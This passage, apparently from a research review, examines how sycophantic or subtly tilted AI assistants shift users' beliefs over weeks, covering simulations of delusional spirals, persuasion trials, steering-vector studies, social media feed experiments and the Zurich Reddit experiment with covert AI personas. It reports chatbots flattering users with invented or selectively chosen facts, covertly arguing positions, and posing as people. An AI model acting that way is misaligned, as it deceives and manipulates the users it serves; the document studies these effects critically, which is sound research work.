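She starts out 50% confident in the false answer. Each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), so one reply for the false answer raises her confidence in it to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She becomes 99% sure of it once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy, from 0 to 100% of replies in steps of ten points.

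The feedback fits in one line. If a share *π* of replies is sycophantic, and the user's confidence in the false answer is *q*, the chance that the next reply supports the false answer is

0.4 × (1 − *π*) + *πq*

With half the replies sycophantic, that chance is 45% at the start. It rises to 50% when she is 60% confident and to 65% when she is 90% confident. Once her confidence passes 60%, each reply is more likely than not to push her further from the truth. If fewer than about 17% of replies are sycophantic, this never happens, because even a user who is certain of the false answer will hear more against it than for it.

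In the simulations, an impartial bot almost never caused a catastrophic spiral. The rate of spirals rose with sycophancy. It was already significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached one half when all of them were. Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invented facts at random instead of tailoring them to the user. This bot caused fewer spirals at every frequency of such replies, so tailoring does harm beyond the effect of the false information itself.

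### Truthful bots and informed users

Stopping the bot from inventing facts is one possible remedy, but a truthful sycophant can still choose which of its two data points to report. When the user states the false view, both points contradict her 36% of the time. In the other 64% of such rounds, the bot reports a point that supports her, while an impartial bot would support her in only 40% of rounds.

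The rules are simple enough that we can calculate the chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false answer in a conversation with no time limit. The rates of reaching it within 100 rounds are lower, especially when sycophancy is mild.

| Sycophantic replies | Bot that may invent facts | Truthful bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

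Truthfulness helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator who checks only the accuracy of an assistant's statements would give the truthful sycophant a perfect score. It is also hard to know what rate of sycophancy to assume for a real assistant. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, while Anthropic counted 9% in guidance conversations, but the two figures come from different tests.

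The other remedy is to warn users. The researchers told the simulated user exactly how the sycophantic strategy worked but not how often the bot used it, so she had to work out both the answer and the bot's reliability from its replies. Spirals became much rarer. With a bot that could invent facts, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot only when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she noticed that the bot kept agreeing with her, stopped trusting it and remained unsure.

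Combining the remedies had the odd result that the truthful sycophant was more dangerous to an informed user than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery. The truthful sycophant caused significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot whenever at least 20% of its replies were sycophantic. Real users may gain less from a warning than the simulated user did. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose chat transcripts show that they kept spiralling after they came to suspect sycophancy.

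### A test with a hidden rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reaches a similar conclusion by algebra and then tests it on people. In its model, a user has seen some evidence and holds several hypotheses with varying confidence. She picks one, with probability proportional to her confidence in it, and tells the AI. If the AI is unbiased, it replies with an example drawn from the world, and over many rounds she approaches the truth. A sycophantic AI instead draws its example as if her hypothesis were true.

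Averaged over many such users, the examples exactly match what they already expected, so their average belief doesn't change. That is, the expected value of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) is *p*(*h* | *d*₀), where *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ the original evidence and *d*₁ the AI's example. But each user who keeps receiving examples made to fit her own hypothesis becomes surer of it, even though the users as a group learn nothing.

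The researchers tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and got a new sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly assigned how the model chose its sequences.

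| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The last row is the most worrying because it shows the model's ordinary behaviour. Without being told to flatter, the model left people about as confident as the version designed to confirm their guesses did. They were also only a fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random sequences. Another group, whose AI praised them enthusiastically but had no instructions on choosing sequences, found the rule 11.8% of the time.

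The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery, because the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not significant (*p* = 0.14). More people dropped out of the random-sequence group than out of the others, and 16% of it gave no final confidence rating. If all of those people are counted as failures, about a quarter of the group still found the rule. The puzzle is also unusually favourable to the theory, because a narrow guess can fit every example and still be wrong, and participants have no reason to care about the answer. People considering a question about rent caps, by contrast, already have opinions, interests and other sources of information.

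### What a simulation can show about people

Chandra and colleagues show by simulation that flattery can be enough to lead someone to a false belief even if she reasons perfectly from what she assumes, so an evaluator can't dismiss spirals as a problem of gullible users. Their model also helps evaluators decide what to measure, since it predicts that replies will push harder as the user grows more confident and that a test of accuracy will miss some of the danger.

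The simulation can't show how many real users spiral, because the rates depend on numbers that the researchers chose. They report that other settings change the rates but not the pattern. The simulated user has no other sources of information, such as friends or newspapers, never checks the replies, and discusses one question for a hundred rounds. The simulated user also treats every reply as new evidence, whereas a real person might notice the repetition.

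The model also assumes that the user never forgets. Suppose instead that she has one round a week and the evidence in her mind fades with the running example's half-life of four weeks. Then a bot that supported the false answer every time could make her at most about 93% sure of it, which is below the 99% threshold. If she had a hundred rounds in one weekend, the evidence would have almost no time to fade. The model therefore describes the few people who have very long conversations much better than the many who ask an occasional question.

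Chandra and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call their ideal reasoner an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. It reasons perfectly, but it acts on everything the chatbot says and, in the main simulation, starts from a false assumption about the chatbot. A stubborn user who ignores most of what a chatbot says would reason worse but be safer. Trials are needed to find out whether real users are more like the ideal reasoner or the stubborn user.

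## Testing accumulation in randomised trials that last weeks

The accumulation model's prediction depends on estimates of exposure, potency and half-life, so an error in any of them affects the prediction. A trial that lasts weeks can measure the outcome directly. Researchers randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in their tilt, let them use those assistants repeatedly, and compare their beliefs at the end. Few such trials exist, and they have studied quite different kinds of influence.

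### Separating repetition from strength

In the basic trial, one group uses a tilted assistant, and two baseline groups use either a neutral assistant or no AI. If the groups' beliefs differ at the end, one memorable answer could have caused the whole difference, rather than many small effects adding up. To rule that out, researchers also need a group that gets the tilt only once.

Suppose a trial of the assistant in the running example lasts eight weeks, and everyone who has an assistant asks it two questions about rents a week. If effects add up and fade as the model assumes, a survey straight after the last answer should find these shifts:

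| Group | Answers received | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated slight tilt | 16 slightly tilted | 0.09 SD |
| Single slight tilt | 15 neutral, then one slightly tilted | 0.01 SD |
| Single strong tilt | 15 neutral, then one with 16 times the tilt | 0.16 SD |
| Neutral | 16 neutral | 0 |
| No AI | none | 0 |

Comparing a single slight tilt with sixteen slight ones measures the effect of repetition, and comparing it with a single strong tilt measures the effect of strength.

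The timing of the single doses matters because their effects fade. If people got the strong answer in the first week, only 0.04 SD of its effect would be left at the final survey. That fading alone would make sixteen slight tilts look more than twice as effective as one strong one.

Surveys during the trial also help show whether an effect is growing. An effect that appears in the first week and then stays level is not accumulating, whatever its size at the end.

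With accurate baseline measures, about 640 people per group would be enough to detect the shift from sixteen slight tilts. A group that size would be too small to detect the shift from a single slight tilt, but its results could rule out the possibility that one answer caused most of the sixteen-tilt shift.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then talked once with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

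Over the eight weeks, the covert arguments moved people's attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. On a two-option question about the policy, those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The overt conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. If it faded as fast as the effects that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured, it would shrink to about 0.14 SD after a month, still four times the stealth effect.

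By the usual sample-size formula, a two-group trial would need about 13,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, or about 4,900 if it adjusted for earlier answers that correlate at 0.8 with later ones. If Kalla's experiment had three equal groups, each had about 1,050 people. That implies a margin of error of roughly 0.085 SD without adjustment and 0.05 SD with it, so the true effect could plausibly be zero. It could also be close to the 0.09 SD that the running example predicts after eight weeks, which is inside the wider interval and just outside the narrower one. The experiment is weak evidence of the stealth effect's exact size, but much stronger evidence that it was far smaller than the overt effect.

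The chatbot argued against each user's prior view, so the result is little evidence of what eight weeks of sycophantic agreement would do. Arguing against every user's view is also harder than consistently favouring one side, since an assistant that favours rent caps meets no resistance from users who already want them. Because everyone had a chatbot, the experiment measures how much the stealth instructions added to the effect on people's opinions, not the effect of using an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.

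### What could explain the small shift

Taken at face value, 0.034 SD is a little more than a third of the running example's prediction. The simplest explanation is that the policy came up much less often than twice a week, the rate used in that example.

The same average could come from a few answers with large effects or many with small ones. The table below assumes that effects have a half-life of four weeks and that occasions are spread evenly over the trial. The last column gives the prediction for someone who raised the policy twice a week throughout, if effects simply add up.

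| Times the policy came up, per user | Immediate shift each time | Eight-week drift of a user who raised it twice a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 SD | 0.57 SD |
| 4 | 0.016 SD | 0.14 SD |
| 16 | 0.004 SD | 0.03 SD |

A trial of this kind needs to report how many times the policy came up per user alongside its effect. The same effect would mean that stealth persuasion barely works if the policy came up sixteen times, but works rather well if it came up once. In the second case, it could matter a great deal in a city where the policy is the main news.

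Fast fading would also fit the result, because a half-life of four days would keep the drift in the running example at about 0.03 SD. Surveying people again after the covert nudges stopped would help distinguish fast fading from low exposure, because a short-lived effect would disappear within days.

A small average shift could also come from a few people whose opinions moved a lot. If 5% of users shifted by 0.68 SD and nobody else moved, the average shift would be 0.034 SD. The spread of opinions would widen by only about 1%, too little to detect with a thousand people per group. I doubt any trial of affordable size could settle this from the spread alone, so researchers would need to identify likely heavy users in advance and recruit more of them.

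### Twenty-one sessions against one

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied both the strength of an AI's *relationship-seeking* behaviour and how often people talked to it. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, simulates emotion, claims lived experience and confides in the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, 21 sessions in all. In a separate trial, 1,506 others had one session and answered a final survey about five weeks later.

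Kirk and colleagues controlled the strength with a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that can be added to these at one stage of the processing to make the replies show more of some trait. They trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of contrasting replies, then multiplied it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it to Meta's Llama 3.1. The model's replies ranged from cold and formal to very intimate.

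Written instructions control a model less reliably than steering does, because users can persuade the model to drop them. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point. An evaluator could train a similar vector for a lean on rent caps and apply it very weakly, though only in a model with downloadable weights. Steering may also change more than the intended trait. In this trial, models steered to be more relationship-seeking also became much more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two traits.

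People found the model most engaging, and grew most attached to it, at a strength of 0.5, and less so at 1. An evaluator who tested only the strongest version and scaled the result down would have underestimated the effect of a moderate one. This matters in practice because the median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of 0.28. But belief that AI is really conscious rose linearly with strength, so a dose-response curve fitted to one outcome may be wrong for another, even in the same people.

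In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to four points. But sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, and it grew faster with relationship-seeking AI, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. So even when people habituate on a measure of enjoyment, other effects may not be wearing off.

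The result closest to drift concerns beliefs about AI in general. After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking versions scored 4.93 points higher on a 0–100 measure of belief that AI is conscious, has feelings and is aware of itself. That is about 0.2 SD, using the SD of 25 points assumed earlier. In the single-session trial, the difference was 0.88 points and not significant. The researchers had not set the model to argue that AI is conscious, though its talk of feelings implied this.

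Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated interactions before they generalise from one AI to AI systems at large. The gap between the two trials is probably too large to be chance, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials. They also measured these beliefs straight after the last session in the 21-session trial, but a month after the session in the single-session trial, so some of the gap may be due to effects fading over that month.

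A single session may still have a small effect. If each session added 0.23 points and nothing faded, 21 sessions would add about 4.9. A study with a margin of error of around two points could not detect 0.23, so the two trials are compatible both with effects that add up session by session and with an effect that appears only after enough repeated use.

### Three weeks of sycophancy

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged their views, or no AI. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

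The underlying model, GPT-4o, tends to affirm users by default, so for the neutral AI the researchers added a second step that removed affirming language from each draft reply. Using a neutral AI makes the comparison more informative than one between a flattering AI and a critical one.

Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on intellectual humility (0.01 SD), on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person (0.06 SD), or on how well they felt other people understood them (−0.08 SD). With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.15 SD before adjusting for earlier answers. These results are evidence against large changes, but they can't rule out the 0.05 SD change that the running example predicts after three weeks.

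The most interesting null result is for certainty, because in the simulations of delusional spirals, agreement makes users more certain with every round. People who used the sycophantic AI were no more certain of their perspectives than people who used the neutral one, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. However, participants chose from 16 topics and the AI remembered nothing between sessions, so a spiral about any one belief had little chance to develop. A fairer test would have participants discuss the same grievance for three weeks with an assistant that remembers it.

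The sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral AI did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), but the time they spent with others didn't change. People also became more inclined to take personal problems to the AI relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. That shift appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a quick adjustment than accumulation. Of the ratings people gave after each session, only the feeling that the AI understood them grew over time.

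A four-week study of Italian adults, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. It analysed 770 people who talked once a week with one of four models, always on the same topic, such as climate change. People's conviction in their first position showed what the researchers call inertia. But everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't show how conviction would have changed without one. The website also prompted users to look for mistakes in the AI's arguments. The word "only" in the title is stronger than this design supports, because opinion change was self-reported and the researchers identified susceptible people from patterns in the same data.

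### Does laboratory persuasion happen in ordinary use?

Kalla draws the broad conclusion from the eight-week experiment that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into overtly persuasive conversations. Others had been moving towards the same view. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes under "enforced exposure". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods, but not radically cheaper.

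In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects outside the laboratory and finds almost none. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, but polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7% of them replied.

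The election results are weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a polling error has many possible causes. The results also concern advertising, even if the advertisements were made with AI. The 1.7% response rate is stronger evidence because it measures the obstacle directly.

Getting people's attention is much less of an obstacle for an assistant they already use. A campaign has to interrupt a voter, whereas the woman writing to her landlord opened the chat herself and will read the reply. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. A sycophantic assistant doesn't need to capture anyone's attention either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

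Kalla's experiment is stronger evidence than the elections because it tested an assistant in ordinary use. But it covered only one policy for eight weeks, and its average effect depends on how often the subject came up. A null result on a familiar economic policy might not hold for a new question on which people have no settled view, or for users who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

The laboratory findings remain sound measurements of what happens once a conversation begins. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a version of the contest with expert persuaders described earlier, reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These experiments estimate potency under full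 attention, whereas the field experiment estimates potency and exposure together. For a subject that seldom comes up, their combined effect can be tiny even when potency is high. Quoting the laboratory figure as the effect of everyday use assumes that each person has one long political argument with a chatbot.

### Dropout and users who never raise the subject

Participants drop out of long trials. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who began the daily conversations, by paying £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks and allowing one missed session a week. Dropout did not differ between versions of the AI. In the Italian study, 814 people out of a target sample of 2,545 completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient with chatbots.

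Members of a no-AI group have less to do, so they may drop out at a different rate from people with an AI. In the sycophancy trial, 84.3% of people with an AI completed all 12 sessions, while 90% of the no-AI group completed their two surveys. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout, but their test statistic (χ² = 2.05, *p* = 0.36) fits a comparison of only the three AI groups. If 84.3% and 90% were the shares answering the final survey, Lee bounds would lie about 0.13 SD either side of an estimate, which is more than most of the effects in the trial. Comparisons between the AI groups are safer. Giving the no-AI group a similar task, such as writing about the same dilemmas alone, would help even out dropout.

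In a field trial, many people stay to the end but never mention the subject. Dropping them afterwards is risky because a tilted answer might make someone ask more questions, and the remaining groups would no longer be alike. Researchers can safely select people by their first message on the subject, since it comes before any tilted answer. They can record who sends one in both the tilted and neutral groups, and compare only those people. If 40% of users raised the subject and the average shift across all users were 0.034 SD, the shift among those 40% would be 0.085 SD. The comparison of all users should still come first, since it estimates the assistant's effect on its users as a whole.

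### Consent when the influence is hidden

Researchers studying unnoticed influence can't tell participants exactly what they are testing, at least not at the start. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts without users' consent on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate one another's opinions. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity. The accounts adopted personas, including a trauma counsellor, and tailored replies using guesses about users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics.

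The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The forum's users had no chance to refuse, and the researchers did not need false identities or profiling to find out whether AI arguments change minds. These objections stand despite the best defence of such an experiment, which is that people behave naturally only when they don't know they are in one.

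Researchers can hide a chatbot's bias from participants without hiding the trial itself. Participants can agree to use a chatbot that researchers may have altered, knowing they will learn how at the end. If every group gets the same notice, the comparison between them stays fair, though the result then applies to users who have some reason to be wary. The notice may make little difference, since warnings did not measurably reduce the effect of biased autocomplete.

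Kirk and colleagues used further protections. Participants gave informed consent and could press a button during any conversation to report harm and end the session. They received educational material each week and a full explanation afterwards. In a trial of political influence, researchers should also keep the tilted answers factually true and avoid questions on which participants are about to vote.

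Telling participants at the end how the assistant influenced them may not undo the influence, and in the autocomplete experiments it did not. Researchers should therefore present the arguments that the assistant left out, then survey participants again to see whether the shift has gone. If it hasn't, the study has changed someone's politics, so researchers should warn participants beforehand that this could happen.

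It would be wrong, even with consent, to spend weeks affirming the beliefs of a person who is losing touch with reality, so randomised trials will mostly exclude the users for whom sycophancy may be most dangerous. If an assistant is already biased, a company can avoid part of this problem by correcting the bias for a randomly chosen half of its users first. The other half are treated no worse than they would have been without the trial, provided the company corrects their assistant too when the trial ends.

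## Measuring drift in live feeds and chatbots

The strongest evidence comes from a company correcting a lean in its product for a random half of users before the rest, which creates an experiment under ordinary conditions of use. Outside researchers can get evidence nearly as strong by altering what volunteers see in their browsers. Surveys linked to usage data are weaker because people choose how much they use a system, and conversation logs alone are weaker still. Researchers have run several good experiments on social media feeds, but most studies of chatbots in ordinary use still rely on logs.

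### Held-back groups and staggered releases

Suppose the company in the running example keeps a random 5% of its new users on a neutral version for a year, then surveys them and an equal number of ordinary users. Detecting a drift of 0.12 SD takes about 1,090 replies from each group. If one user in twenty replies, the company must invite about 22,000 people per group, which is easy for a large provider. With about three million invitations per group, it could detect a single nudge of 0.01 SD.

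The survey has to ask about beliefs, which nobody did when OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users. If the held-back group stays on an older version that favours rent caps just as much, both groups will drift together and the comparison won't detect the drift.

A provider that doesn't want to withhold an update for a year can release it to random groups at different times. All the groups live through the same news, so a difference between them on any day comes from the update. The comparison becomes less accurate once everyone has the update. Suppose half the users get a leaning version now and the other half get it eight weeks later. In the four weeks after the second release, the late group moves 0.06 SD, but the early group is still drifting and moves another 0.015 SD. An analyst who used the early group as the baseline would report 0.045 SD, a quarter too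 low.

If the provider releases the update to everyone on the same day, analysts can only compare results before and after, and any news that week could also explain a change.

### Experiments on social media feeds

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics to change the feeds of consenting users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Over three months, their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

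In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) instead demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36% of what treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more. That result is precise, but not precise enough to rule out the running example's drift of 0.10 SD after twelve weeks.

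Outside researchers have since found ways to change feeds without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so the results are unlikely to reflect a wish to please the researchers.

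For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could change what people saw without an extension, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

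The longest of these experiments lasted six months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One added news from credible outlets, and another promoted posts that a model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a replica of YouTube and ran four experiments with videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of them, people chose each new video from four recommendations. A balanced algorithm offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme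 or became more extreme.

| Experiment | Change | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% less exposure to flagged posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 23% more exposure to flagged posts | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8) |
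| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and current events (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | 0.02 SD, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative algorithms, pooled | 9,386 | 6 months | 0.027 SD less polarized |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or increasingly extreme videos | 8,883 | About 23 minutes | Little or none |

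The degrees are points on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party's supporters.

### Why some feeds moved attitudes and others did not

The experiments changed very different amounts of what people saw. Political posts made up about 7% of a typical Facebook user's feed, and just over half of those came from like-minded sources. Reducing these like-minded political posts by a third would have affected only about 1% of the feed. On X, flagged posts made up almost 11% of the feed, and the extension demoted nearly all of them. Piccardi and colleagues had also screened out people whose feeds contained little politics.

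The change on the YouTube replica was smaller still. Slanted recommendations raised the share of videos from a person's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is a quarter to a half of one video. The assigned opening video, which was the same for everyone in a group, had more effect. Among moderates, starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video moved attitudes by up to two or three times the smallest algorithm effect the experiments could reliably detect. The experiments could therefore detect persuasion, but the algorithm changed what people watched too little to have much chance of persuading them.

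Some of the apparent disagreement comes from imprecise estimates. With the SD of 25 points assumed earlier, 2.1 degrees is about 0.08 SD, which is small enough that the Facebook experiment could have missed it.

Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. Switching on X's algorithm changed views on policy priorities, the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only polarization, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect. They suggest that party loyalties are more rigid than opinions on current events. If so, evaluators should look for drift first on questions where people have not yet settled their views.

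None of this shows that the effects of feeds build up. If a week of reordering moves people 2.1 degrees and the effect fades with a half-life of four weeks, months of reordering should move them about 13 degrees, but Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments promoted different content and the longer one measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Still, it suggests that such effects fade within days, or that people get used to the new feed. Stray and colleagues think they measured a settled effect, because users typically take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

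Their estimate has its own weaknesses. It covers one of ten main outcomes and was only just statistically significant, though the effect was in the same direction for all five algorithms. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 entered the final sample, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which probably diluted the effect.

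Randomising individuals also misses the influence users have on one another. Suppose an assistant's lean directly shifts each user by 0.12 SD, and everyone also picks up a quarter of the average shift among their friends, nearly all of whom use the assistant. Ordinary users end up shifted by 0.16 SD and held-back users by 0.04 SD. The experiment measures the difference, 0.12 SD, and misses a quarter of the total. Holding back whole cities would capture most of that missing quarter, but the comparison would then need many cities, because local events can shift a whole city's opinion.

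### Switching an algorithm off

In the simple model of accumulation, switching a lean off has an equal and opposite effect to switching it on. With a half-life of four weeks, users in the running example would move about 0.08 SD in either direction after seven weeks. But on X, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 SD to the right, and switching it off left them where they were. The estimate for switching it off has a margin of error of about 0.045 SD, so it rules out a reversal of similar size over those seven weeks.

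Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some began following those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so they would have kept seeing the activists after switching back. The researchers found that such a feed would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people assigned to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

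This explanation is plausible but not proven, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, which takes some effort, and they may have responded differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference, but adjustment can't account for unmeasured traits. A better test would be to switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users and, some weeks later, switch it off for half of them.

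The result also changes how to read the 2020 experiments. Their participants had used Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm before the study began, so finding no effect from removing the algorithm doesn't show that it never had one. A provider should choose its held-back group from new users, because long-standing users may already have drifted and a neutral version might not bring them back.

A recommender can adapt much faster than its users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) found that when partisan viewers turned to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting their history within about 30 videos. An AI assistant with a long memory might adapt more slowly, as a list of followed accounts does. If it has stored that a user supports the rent cap, it may keep tailoring answers to that opinion after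 the company has corrected the lean. An experiment on switching off a lean should therefore also vary whether the assistant keeps its memory.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes two field experiments in which researchers paid a random sample of users to deactivate their accounts. A 2018 deactivation experiment reduced political polarization, according to Gauthier and colleagues. They note that deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, whereas changing the feed does not. An evaluator could get a no-AI baseline the same way, by paying people to give up their AI assistants, provided they didn't switch to other assistants.

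### Panels and the problem of heavy users

Evaluators who can't change a system can survey its users several times and, with their permission, link the answers to their usage. But a correlation between usage and belief wouldn't by itself show that the system changed anyone's mind, because people who already support a rent cap strongly may ask a chatbot more about rents. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* makes the same objection to correlations between social media use and polarization, since people shape their own experience online.

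Even a choice as small as a feed setting can divide users into groups that differ in other ways. On X, 63% of users who had chosen the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56% of those on the algorithmic feed. The chronological group also used the platform more often and more for news. Comparing the two groups' opinions would have mixed the effect of the feed with the effects of these differences.

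Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones controls for differences between people that don't change over time, such as education. It doesn't control for events that change both usage and belief. A rent increase might turn a tenant in favour of the rent cap and also lead her to ask the assistant about it. Frequent surveys can show whether her opinion changed before she asked, which would count against the assistant as the cause. But if she asked first, the rent increase could still explain both. Panels are therefore most useful for finding groups whose beliefs are changing fast, which researchers can then study in a randomised test.

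### Looking for change in chat logs

Logs record what people wrote, sometimes over months, but usually include no survey of their beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for a fall in the variety of ideas that people raise with chatbots, as a sign of drift across a whole population.

Their theory is that models learn opinions from users and repeat them back, and users mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. In the mathematical version, each of *n* people gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂ relative to their own, and the AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁. If *n*λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group grows more and more confident in a false answer, because everyone keeps recounting the same evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups,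 so the condition doesn't automatically hold for millions of users.

To test the theory, they took about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection described earlier, and arranged the concepts in them into a tree, with similar concepts on the same branch. They measured diversity as

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T* / *Tᵤᵥ*) / log *T*

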